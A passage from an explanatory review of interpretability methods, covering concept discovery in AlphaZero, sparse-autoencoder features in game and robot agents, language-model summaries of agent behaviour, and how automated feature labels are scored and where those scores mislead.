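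Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played similar positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play training. However, prototypes also helped more than random positions did when students were tested on random positions, so some of what the students learned was useful well beyond the concept.

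The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network, extracted a set of basis directions from each, and measured how well *k* of those directions could reconstruct the concept:

$$\text{novelty} = \text{error using human games} - \text{error using AlphaZero's games}$$

They kept a concept if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Under 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

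This is a fairly weak test of whether a concept is new to people. The candidates came from AlphaZero's games, so the basis built from those games has an advantage. And a player may understand an idea that rarely comes up in grandmaster games.

The researchers searched mainly in late layers, where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a different chess network. The accuracy with which it encoded human concepts fell from as high as 85% in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use unfamiliar concepts or store familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

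### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each player was tested on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, the players solved the puzzles without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

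| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. According to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the right move counted as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

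All four players improved, but nearly half of the total gain came from the first, who started with the lowest possible score. The combined score of the other three rose from 33% to 49%. Of the 13 concepts, players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, gains on eight concepts and losses on two can't give a standard error below about 0.32. A sign test on the ten concepts that changed gives p = 0.11. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

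The study also had no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The third set may have been easier by chance, or the players may have been getting used to an unusual kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues also suggest that priming may have taught the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. They think this is less likely with players who already look for such moves routinely.

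The grandmaster experiment lacked the most useful control, a group that studied AlphaZero's lines from random positions. The student network experiment included this comparison.

### Learning a concept or learning to expect odd moves

The players can't have improved just by memorizing positions, because the final puzzles were new. Their comments also show that they understood the reasons for particular moves. In one puzzle, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move. After studying its lines, one player explained that the move stops a knight from advancing, protects a pawn, and leaves the queen better placed if White later pushes the b-pawn. The player added that focusing on this push "is not natural", since it opens lines near White's king.

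This is good evidence of understanding one position, but weaker evidence of learning the concept, which is whatever that position shares with the others in its group. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero uses its bishop to provoke a pawn move so that it can sacrifice its queen several moves later. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. That improvement could have come from learning either "improve your pieces and prepare a long-term sacrifice" or just "consider moves that look wrong".

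A player who can solve new puzzles has learned something useful, even if nobody can put it into words. But the player may be finding the correct moves with a different concept from the one the network uses. One test would be to teach a player one concept and compare their improvement on it with their improvement on a concept they haven't studied.

The researchers also didn't test what the 13 concepts do inside AlphaZero. The preprint describes an experiment that amplified concept directions, but it used puzzles that people had labeled with known themes.

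### A guess that looks like a mistake

Researchers can check a feature more easily when they know what the agent has to work out. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small transformer that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent must sort nine objects on a board into four buckets, and a hidden rule determines which bucket accepts each shape. Under one rule, for example, circles go in bucket 0 and squares in bucket 2, while under the other, circles go in bucket 1 and squares in bucket 0. No shape goes in the same bucket under both rules, so one attempt is enough to tell which rule applies.

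Tan and colleagues trained an SAE on the agent's activations when it chose a move. They described individual features using the 64 decisions where each feature was most active, and displayed the top four boards for each. One feature is active when the agent begins a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. Another is active when it puts a square in bucket 2, which always succeeds.

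The first feature shows why it helps to group moments by activation. In a clip of a single game, the first move can look like a mistake if it is rejected or like knowledge if it is accepted. Seen side by side, the openings look like the same guess, which happens to be right under one rule and wrong under the other. The success rate over 64 decisions matters because the four boards alone could easily mislead. If each guess has a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed about one time in 16.

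Tan and colleagues also matched groups of features to the shape and bucket the agent chose. They put a feature in a concept's group if the concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active. They report recall (sensitivity) and precision, the share of the decisions where a group is active in which the concept is present. The earlier discussion of features used "specificity" to mean precision.

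| Concepts | Recall of the group (sensitivity) | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 79% | 72% |
| Four buckets | 100% | 51% |

A group counts as active if any of its features is active, and the groups for buckets are active on about twice as many decisions as they should be. Their perfect sensitivity is therefore less impressive than it looks. Training also favored features of this kind, because it rewarded the SAE for predicting the agent's actions as well as for reconstructing its activations.

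The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about the agent's strategy is qualitative and limited to two closely related rules. They also didn't edit any features. Turning off the "circle in bucket 1" feature at the start of a game would show whether it contributes to the guess or is only correlated with it.

### Features that accompany a robot's failures

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) used features to look for the causes of failure. They studied OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. They recorded 500 simulated rollouts, 50 for each of ten household tasks, and 51.6% of the rollouts succeeded. They then trained an SAE with 2,048 features on activations from the start of the network.

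For each feature, they scored a rollout by its highest average activation over any 40 consecutive steps, then counted how many of the 30 highest-scoring rollouts had succeeded. Within a rollout, they picked the interval where the activation rose most strongly, to see what led up to a failure as well as the failure itself. A vision-language model wrote a label for each feature and task from the three strongest clips and one successful demonstration.

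To check a label, another model read it and predicted which held-out clips would activate the feature. Each score below is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Feature | Successes in top 30 | Label, for one task | Score | Score with another feature's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1 | Arm moves toward the coffee pot's handle without holding the pot | 0.72 | 0.46 |
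| 850 | 1 | Open gripper approaches the middle pot | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 1578 | 28 | Arm carries the object left toward the basket | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 1671 | 26 | Arm carries the can left and puts it in the basket | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Across 12 feature-task pairs, the average score was 0.76 with the correct label and 0.58 with another feature's label. The labels are therefore informative overall, but the label for feature 850 did worse than guessing, and the label for feature 1578 did barely better than another feature's label. With about 24 clips per pair, each score is uncertain by about ±0.2. Rogers and colleagues treat individual labels as hypotheses.

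When the task was to put two pots on the stove, feature 480's activation rose as the arm reached a pot and stayed high while the arm remained nearly still beside it. In a task with a microwave, the same feature was active while the arm held a mug near the open door. The feature resembles the BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the corpus.

The feature is also less strongly linked to failure than it appears from the top 30. It was active in 303 of the 500 rollouts, but only 242 rollouts failed, so it must have been active in at least 61 successful ones.

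Some other features may look related to failure only because they mark a hard task. The top rollouts for feature 850 all came from the task with two pots, where only 12% of rollouts succeeded. Thirty rollouts drawn at random from that task's 50 would include at most one success about 3% of the time. Among 2,048 features, a few are likely to have top rollouts with that few successes by chance.

Predicting failure from all the features together has the same problem. Rogers and colleagues wanted to predict failure while the robot could still recover, so they restored saved moments from failed rollouts and had the robot retry four times from each. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which almost no attempt succeeded. Before that point, the SAE features separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the raw activations, a difference well within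 the uncertainty.

Success rates ranged from 12% to 80% between tasks. Those rates imply that a predictor given only the task would get an AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 rollouts. Much of the early warning could therefore come from recognizing a difficult task, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the 0.71 covers a smaller set of rollouts. A better test would compare failures and successes within the same task.

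Rogers and colleagues describe the features as markers of success or failure rather than causes. They didn't change any features to see whether the robot behaved differently, but they cite Swann and colleagues, who intervened on a robot model and found that some individual features steer its behavior.

### Memorized, reactive and predictive features

*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared seven robot policies to find out whether learning to predict the future changes how a robot behaves and what its features represent. Three were ordinary VLAs, and four were world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

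They sorted features into three types. A memorized feature is active in only a few episodes. A reactive feature responds to what is happening now, such as a grasp, and a predictive one gives evidence about what will happen next. They inspected 45 features per model by hand, looking at the strongest examples and at when in a task each feature was active. A classifier then used seven statistics, such as the share of episodes in which a feature is active, to label nearly 57,000 features.

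The classifier labeled 53% of features predictive in the part of LingBot-VA that represents the imagined future, but never more than 1.2% in the ordinary VLAs. This difference fits the way the models were built, but it's weak evidence about the exact proportions. The researchers had found only 18 clearly predictive features among the 315 they inspected, none of them from an ordinary VLA, and some of the statistics mean something different for models that don't produce an imagined future.

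Mai and colleagues suggest that predictive features help explain why world-action models tend to handle objects more cleanly. Cosmos, a world-action model, is an exception. It disturbed the wrong objects less than the other six policies did, yet at most 6% of its features in any part of the network counted as predictive. The researchers attribute this to a design that mixes predictions and actions together. They made no interventions and call the evidence associative.

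Some of the clearest findings came from measuring behavior. On one set of tasks, Cosmos succeeded 98.0% of the time and a VLA called π0.5 succeeded 96.6% of the time, but π0.5 pushed the wrong objects about 40 times as far. On a harder set, π0.5's movements looked smooth mostly because it often barely moved. It failed this way in 53% of all rollouts, which made up nearly all of its failures.

### Moments that nobody thought to look for

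A robot arm sitting still beside a pot would probably rank low by importance, since every action is about equally useless, and low by surprise, like the CoinRun agent stuck against the wall. Ranking moments by feature 480 put these stalls at the top, though no one had set out to find them.

The results for π0.5 show that a simple measure of movement can find them too, but someone has to think of measuring movement. Similarly, a table of first moves would have revealed the opening guess in the Game of Hidden Rules, but someone would have had to think of making one. Features are most useful here for suggesting what to measure. For AlphaZero, they also group positions by a shared plan, which would be much harder to do from the moves alone.

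The recordings limit which explanations of a feature its examples can suggest. For each task, the robot always started from the same 50 arrangements, and the puzzle agent faced only two rules. A feature that responds whenever the gripper is near a pot would look like a stall detector if the gripper rarely stayed near a pot except when the robot stalled. The examples also omit relevant moments that don't activate the feature, as with SAE features for text.

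Researchers could place the gripper beside the pot in the middle of a successful grasp and check whether feature 480 is still active. They could also set the feature to zero during a stall. If the arm then picked up the pot, the feature would be part of the cause of the stall, but if the arm didn't move, the feature might only reflect that the arm is stuck.

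## Language models that write summaries of agents and features

A vision-language model wrote the labels for the robot features from a few clips. Language models can also summarize a whole agent from the record of every step in many rollouts. *From Actions to Words* does this with a system called SySLLM, which it compares with a baseline of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

### From rollouts to a written summary

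SySLLM first turns each step of a rollout into text. Most of the tests used MiniGrid, a set of small games in which an agent moves around a grid. A program with fixed rules lists what the agent can see, such as a locked door ahead and a key to the left, and names the action it takes. The system stores this text with the rewards for 50 episodes per agent. It then works as follows:

1. It gives GPT-4 Turbo the stored steps, a description of the game and its objective, and instructions for writing a summary.
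2. If the record is too long for the language model to read at once, it splits the record, has the model summarize each part, and then has it summarize the summaries.
3. It collects several candidate summaries. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, an earlier version of the paper, used ten.
4. It converts each candidate into a vector, ranks the candidates by their distance from the average, and keeps one from the middle of the ranking. Candidates near the average tend to be general, and those further away contain more detail.

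The language model selects what to include without a selection score, and its summary can describe habits that a few clips might not make obvious. For example, the summary of an agent that could see only nearby squares described it as following the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle.

Six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning checked SySLLM's summaries. They watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries under the same guidelines. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and counted a full match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. Across eight agents, SySLLM covered 84% of the students' claims on average, and the students accepted 84% of its claims.

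The share of an expert's points that the summary included depended heavily on the expert. For an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door, the summary included half of one expert's points and 92% of another's. Both experts had watched the same video, so some of this gap must come from what each chose to write down.

The summary of an agent that had to cross a room with walls in it included the clearest invented claim, that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Every expert who judged this claim rejected it. It may have come from the text record, which lists visible objects at every step, whether or not the agent's choice depends on them.

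Experts can also accept a doubtful claim. One agent in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, chose all its actions at random. The published points from its summary include "Predictable Behavior" and a high frequency of doing nothing, although a random agent chooses to do nothing no more often than any other action. This summary had the highest acceptance rate of the eight, 93%.

Telling the language model the game's objective is also risky. With the CoinRun agent, 50 ordinary levels would contain nothing to contradict the idea that the agent was trying to reach the coin.

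In a separate study, 192 people compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on three agents that played the key-and-door game. After watching two minutes of ordinary play, 75.5% preferred SySLLM's written summary. One participant said that the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random and "The summary explains why." But SySLLM has no access to the agent's network, so any reason it gives is a guess based on behavior.

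Participants then matched a summary to one of three short videos. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents (Admoni and colleagues report p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). For the agent with the narrow view, people who read the text were significantly more confident, but not significantly more accurate. The study therefore shows that people like written summaries, but gives little reason to think these help them understand the agent better than the other kind does.

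### Writing and scoring a label for a feature

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard way to automate feature descriptions. They used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe it, the explaining model receives text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short account of what activates the neuron. A language model then receives only this label and some text, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predicted ones *â*:

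$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Predicting 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0 gives a perfect score of 1, because the score ignores scale. Predicting 0, 8, 8, 0 and 0 gives 0.61, because it wrongly predicts an activation on the second token.

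OpenAI's announcement, which AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024) reproduces, acknowledges that the vast majority of the neuron labels scored poorly and that GPT-4's labels were worse than people's. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the labels with the most confident scores had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts the labels named.

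A label can also score well because the test is easy. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 100 passages in a pool of a million contain "stop", with 20 after "don't", 10 after "won't", and 70 elsewhere.

| Label | Activating passages that fit the label | Fitting passages that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 30% |
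| "stop" after "don't" | 67% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

Scoring usually mixes activating passages with random ones. A hundred random passages from this pool would almost never include one of the 70 that show the flaw in the first label, "stop", so that label would look perfect.

### Top examples or the whole range

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) changed both how the examples are chosen and how the label is scored. For each SAE feature, they showed 40 short passages to Llama 3.1 70B, taking them either from the top activations or from the whole range of activations.

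The researchers scored labels in two ways that don't require predicting how strong each activation is. In detection, a language model reads the label and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words activate the feature. Both methods cost at most a fifth as much as predicting every activation, so the researchers could test each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 passages that don't activate the feature.

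Labels written from the top examples were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but they missed many of the weaker activations. On average, labels from the whole range scored higher. Two features show how either choice can fail:

| Feature | Examples shown | Label, shortened | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Top | Something that separates or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
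| Buffers | Whole range | Buffers and zones, "buff", "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Top | Food, leftovers and eating | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions and articles | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The top examples for the buffers feature did not show that it also responds to similar-looking words. For the food feature, the weaker examples apparently obscured a pattern that was clear in the top ones. Guessing would score 0.5, so the last label is almost useless. Scoring the first label only on top passages would have hidden its problem.

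Fuzzing and detection scores can differ for the same label. One feature, mostly active on "is", had the label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", followed by a remark about tone. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It is good enough for recognizing the marked word, but too vague for identifying the passages that activate the feature.

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the language model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. They therefore added a score for how well a label predicts the effect of changing a feature. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this measure, so a low score on the usual tests doesn't mean a feature has no clear meaning.

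### Why descriptions go wrong

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, separate the ways a label can fail by measuring four things:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Does text written from the label activate the feature more than ordinary text does? |
| Responsiveness | In natural text, do passages that fit the label activate it more than others? |
| Purity | Do the strongest activations occur only on passages that fit? |
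| Faithfulness | Does changing the feature's activation produce more output that fits? |

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the probability that a passage that fits the label has a higher activation than one that doesn't. If *p* is 0.9, the score is 0.8.

One feature was active on the expression "under someone's belt", meaning experience someone has, but its label was just "belt". Most natural passages that activated it did contain the word, so responsiveness and purity were high. Clarity was low, because a language model asked to write about belts seldom writes that expression. Another feature reacted strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered its purity, so a more precise label for "each" wouldn't help.

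The same measures help explain why SAE features can be hard to describe even though they are more specific than neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features scored higher than neurons on average for purity (0.69 against 0.61) but lower for clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Clarity fell to 0.46 when the SAE grew from about 16,000 features to 65,000. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, so the labels have to be more exact.

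They also examined labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that another group had optimized to predict the neurons' activations. The 10% of labels with the best prediction scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity. So a label can score well on prediction even if its neuron also responds strongly to things the label leaves out.

FADE uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to rate whether passages fit the label. It agreed with the larger GPT-4o on only 45% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as a partial fit, though the final scores leave out partial fits, which reduces the effect of this disagreement. Puri and colleagues also used FADE to improve the prompts for their own labels, so it isn't an independent test of whether those labels are better than others.

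### Good scores for an untrained language model

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tests whether good scores on these metrics show that a language model has learned anything. It compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on three random versions of each model. The first version is the model before training. The second has random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third is the same as the second, except that it keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.

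The control model kept the trained weights but received a new random input vector for each occurrence of a token. Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions, with 32 active at once. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features per SAE.

For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance (0.5). For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. This helps reconcile the result with the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one.

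A random network can do well because it still processes the same word consistently. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature activated on "papers" in all of its top examples, and its label was about that word. The label describes the feature reasonably well, but it isn't evidence of anything the model learned. Similarly, a clear theme for a random direction in BERT was not evidence that the direction was special.

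Other labels were wrong. For example, in a model with fully random weights, one feature activated on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

To find a difference that the scores missed, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

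Here $p_i$ is token *i*'s share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature active on one token has *H* = 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has *H* = 3. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and didn't grow in the same way. Only the trained model had features with both a wide spread and a good score. The spread can't replace the score, though, because the control's features were widely spread and had poor labels.

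The experiments covered one family of language models and one text dataset, and the researchers repeated them with different random seeds only for the smallest model. Their result is about average scores, which can look the same even when the features behind them are very different. The researchers don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

Paulo and colleagues had tried a different baseline, a random SAE on a trained language model. Its median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE and 0.51 for labels assigned at random. So researchers can use the score to detect an untrained SAE, but may still fail to detect that the underlying language model is untrained.

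### Choosing states for a simulated reader

Predicting activations from a label is one version of a more general test: can a reader reconstruct the behavior from the summary? Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, used this test to choose the summary in the first place. They looked for the set *T* of *k* states and actions that lets a simulated reader *M* best reproduce the agent's policy:

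$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat\pi(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad |T| = k$$

Here π* is the agent's policy, π̂ is the policy the reader infers, and ρ measures how similar they are.

The experiments used one reader that copies what the agent did in similar states and one that infers the agent's goal, the two ways of generalizing described at the beginning. For the copying reader, the program repeatedly adds the example that most reduces errors on the remaining states. For the goal-inferring reader, it picks short runs that rule out as many wrong reward functions as possible.

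Each simulated reader generally did best with a summary chosen for it. The researchers then gave some of the summaries to 147 people, who predicted the agent's action in nine new states. One task used a grid of colored squares, and the other involved choosing drug treatments for simulated HIV patients based on six blood measurements.

| Task | Summary chosen for | Copying reader | Goal-inferring reader | People |
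|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Copying | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | Inferring a goal | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Colored grid | Copying | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Colored grid | Inferring a goal | 11% | 100% | 37% |

The gaps between the simulated readers are large partly because the researchers picked summaries and test states that showed this pattern. In the HIV task, 78% of people described copying from similar cases, and the summary made for copying helped them significantly more. In the grid task, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described copying. Those who inferred a goal were right 66% of the time, and those who copied were right 27% of the time. The choice of summary made no significant difference overall in this task.

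People also used ideas that weren't part of either simulated reader. Some thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although they were told in the instructions that only the colors mattered. This may be why people did much worse than a well-matched simulated reader.

One response is to look for summaries that work for several kinds of reader. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, found such summaries for the HIV task and a small Pac-Man game, but not for the grid. They suggest involving people in the selection.

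### High scores on the same pool

In simulation scoring of features, the label takes the place of the selected states, a language model is the reader, and activations take the place of actions. Lage and colleagues used the reader to choose examples, while Bills and colleagues used it to grade a finished label.

In both cases the score depends on the reader. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B. A language model may also understand a vague label in a way a person wouldn't, just as the simulated readers learned more from a few states than people did.

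No published study of SySLLM has tested its summaries by having readers predict an agent's next action. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose a similar automatic test in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. Their system uses a fixed template to write statements such as "speed is low and distance is high" for each action, then converts them into rules. It measures how often the rules give the agent's recorded action and how many recorded states no statement covers. They also tried using three language models to write the statements, but the models left out some of the data and made mistakes.

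Terra and colleagues also use the rules to play the game, which can lead to states that the recordings don't contain. This matters because a good score on recorded states shows only that the explanation works on those states. Similarly, a label for BERT's neuron 221 could pass this kind of test on one corpus and fail it on another.

The invented driving agent shows how high such a score can be. The summary "It brakes at stop signs it can see and when something is in its way" correctly predicts the action in all seven states other than H, the pedestrian at night, and would do equally well on more daytime states like them. Adding H to the pool helps only if someone looks at the individual errors, because the summary would still score 99.9% in a pool of 1,000 states with one pedestrian at night.
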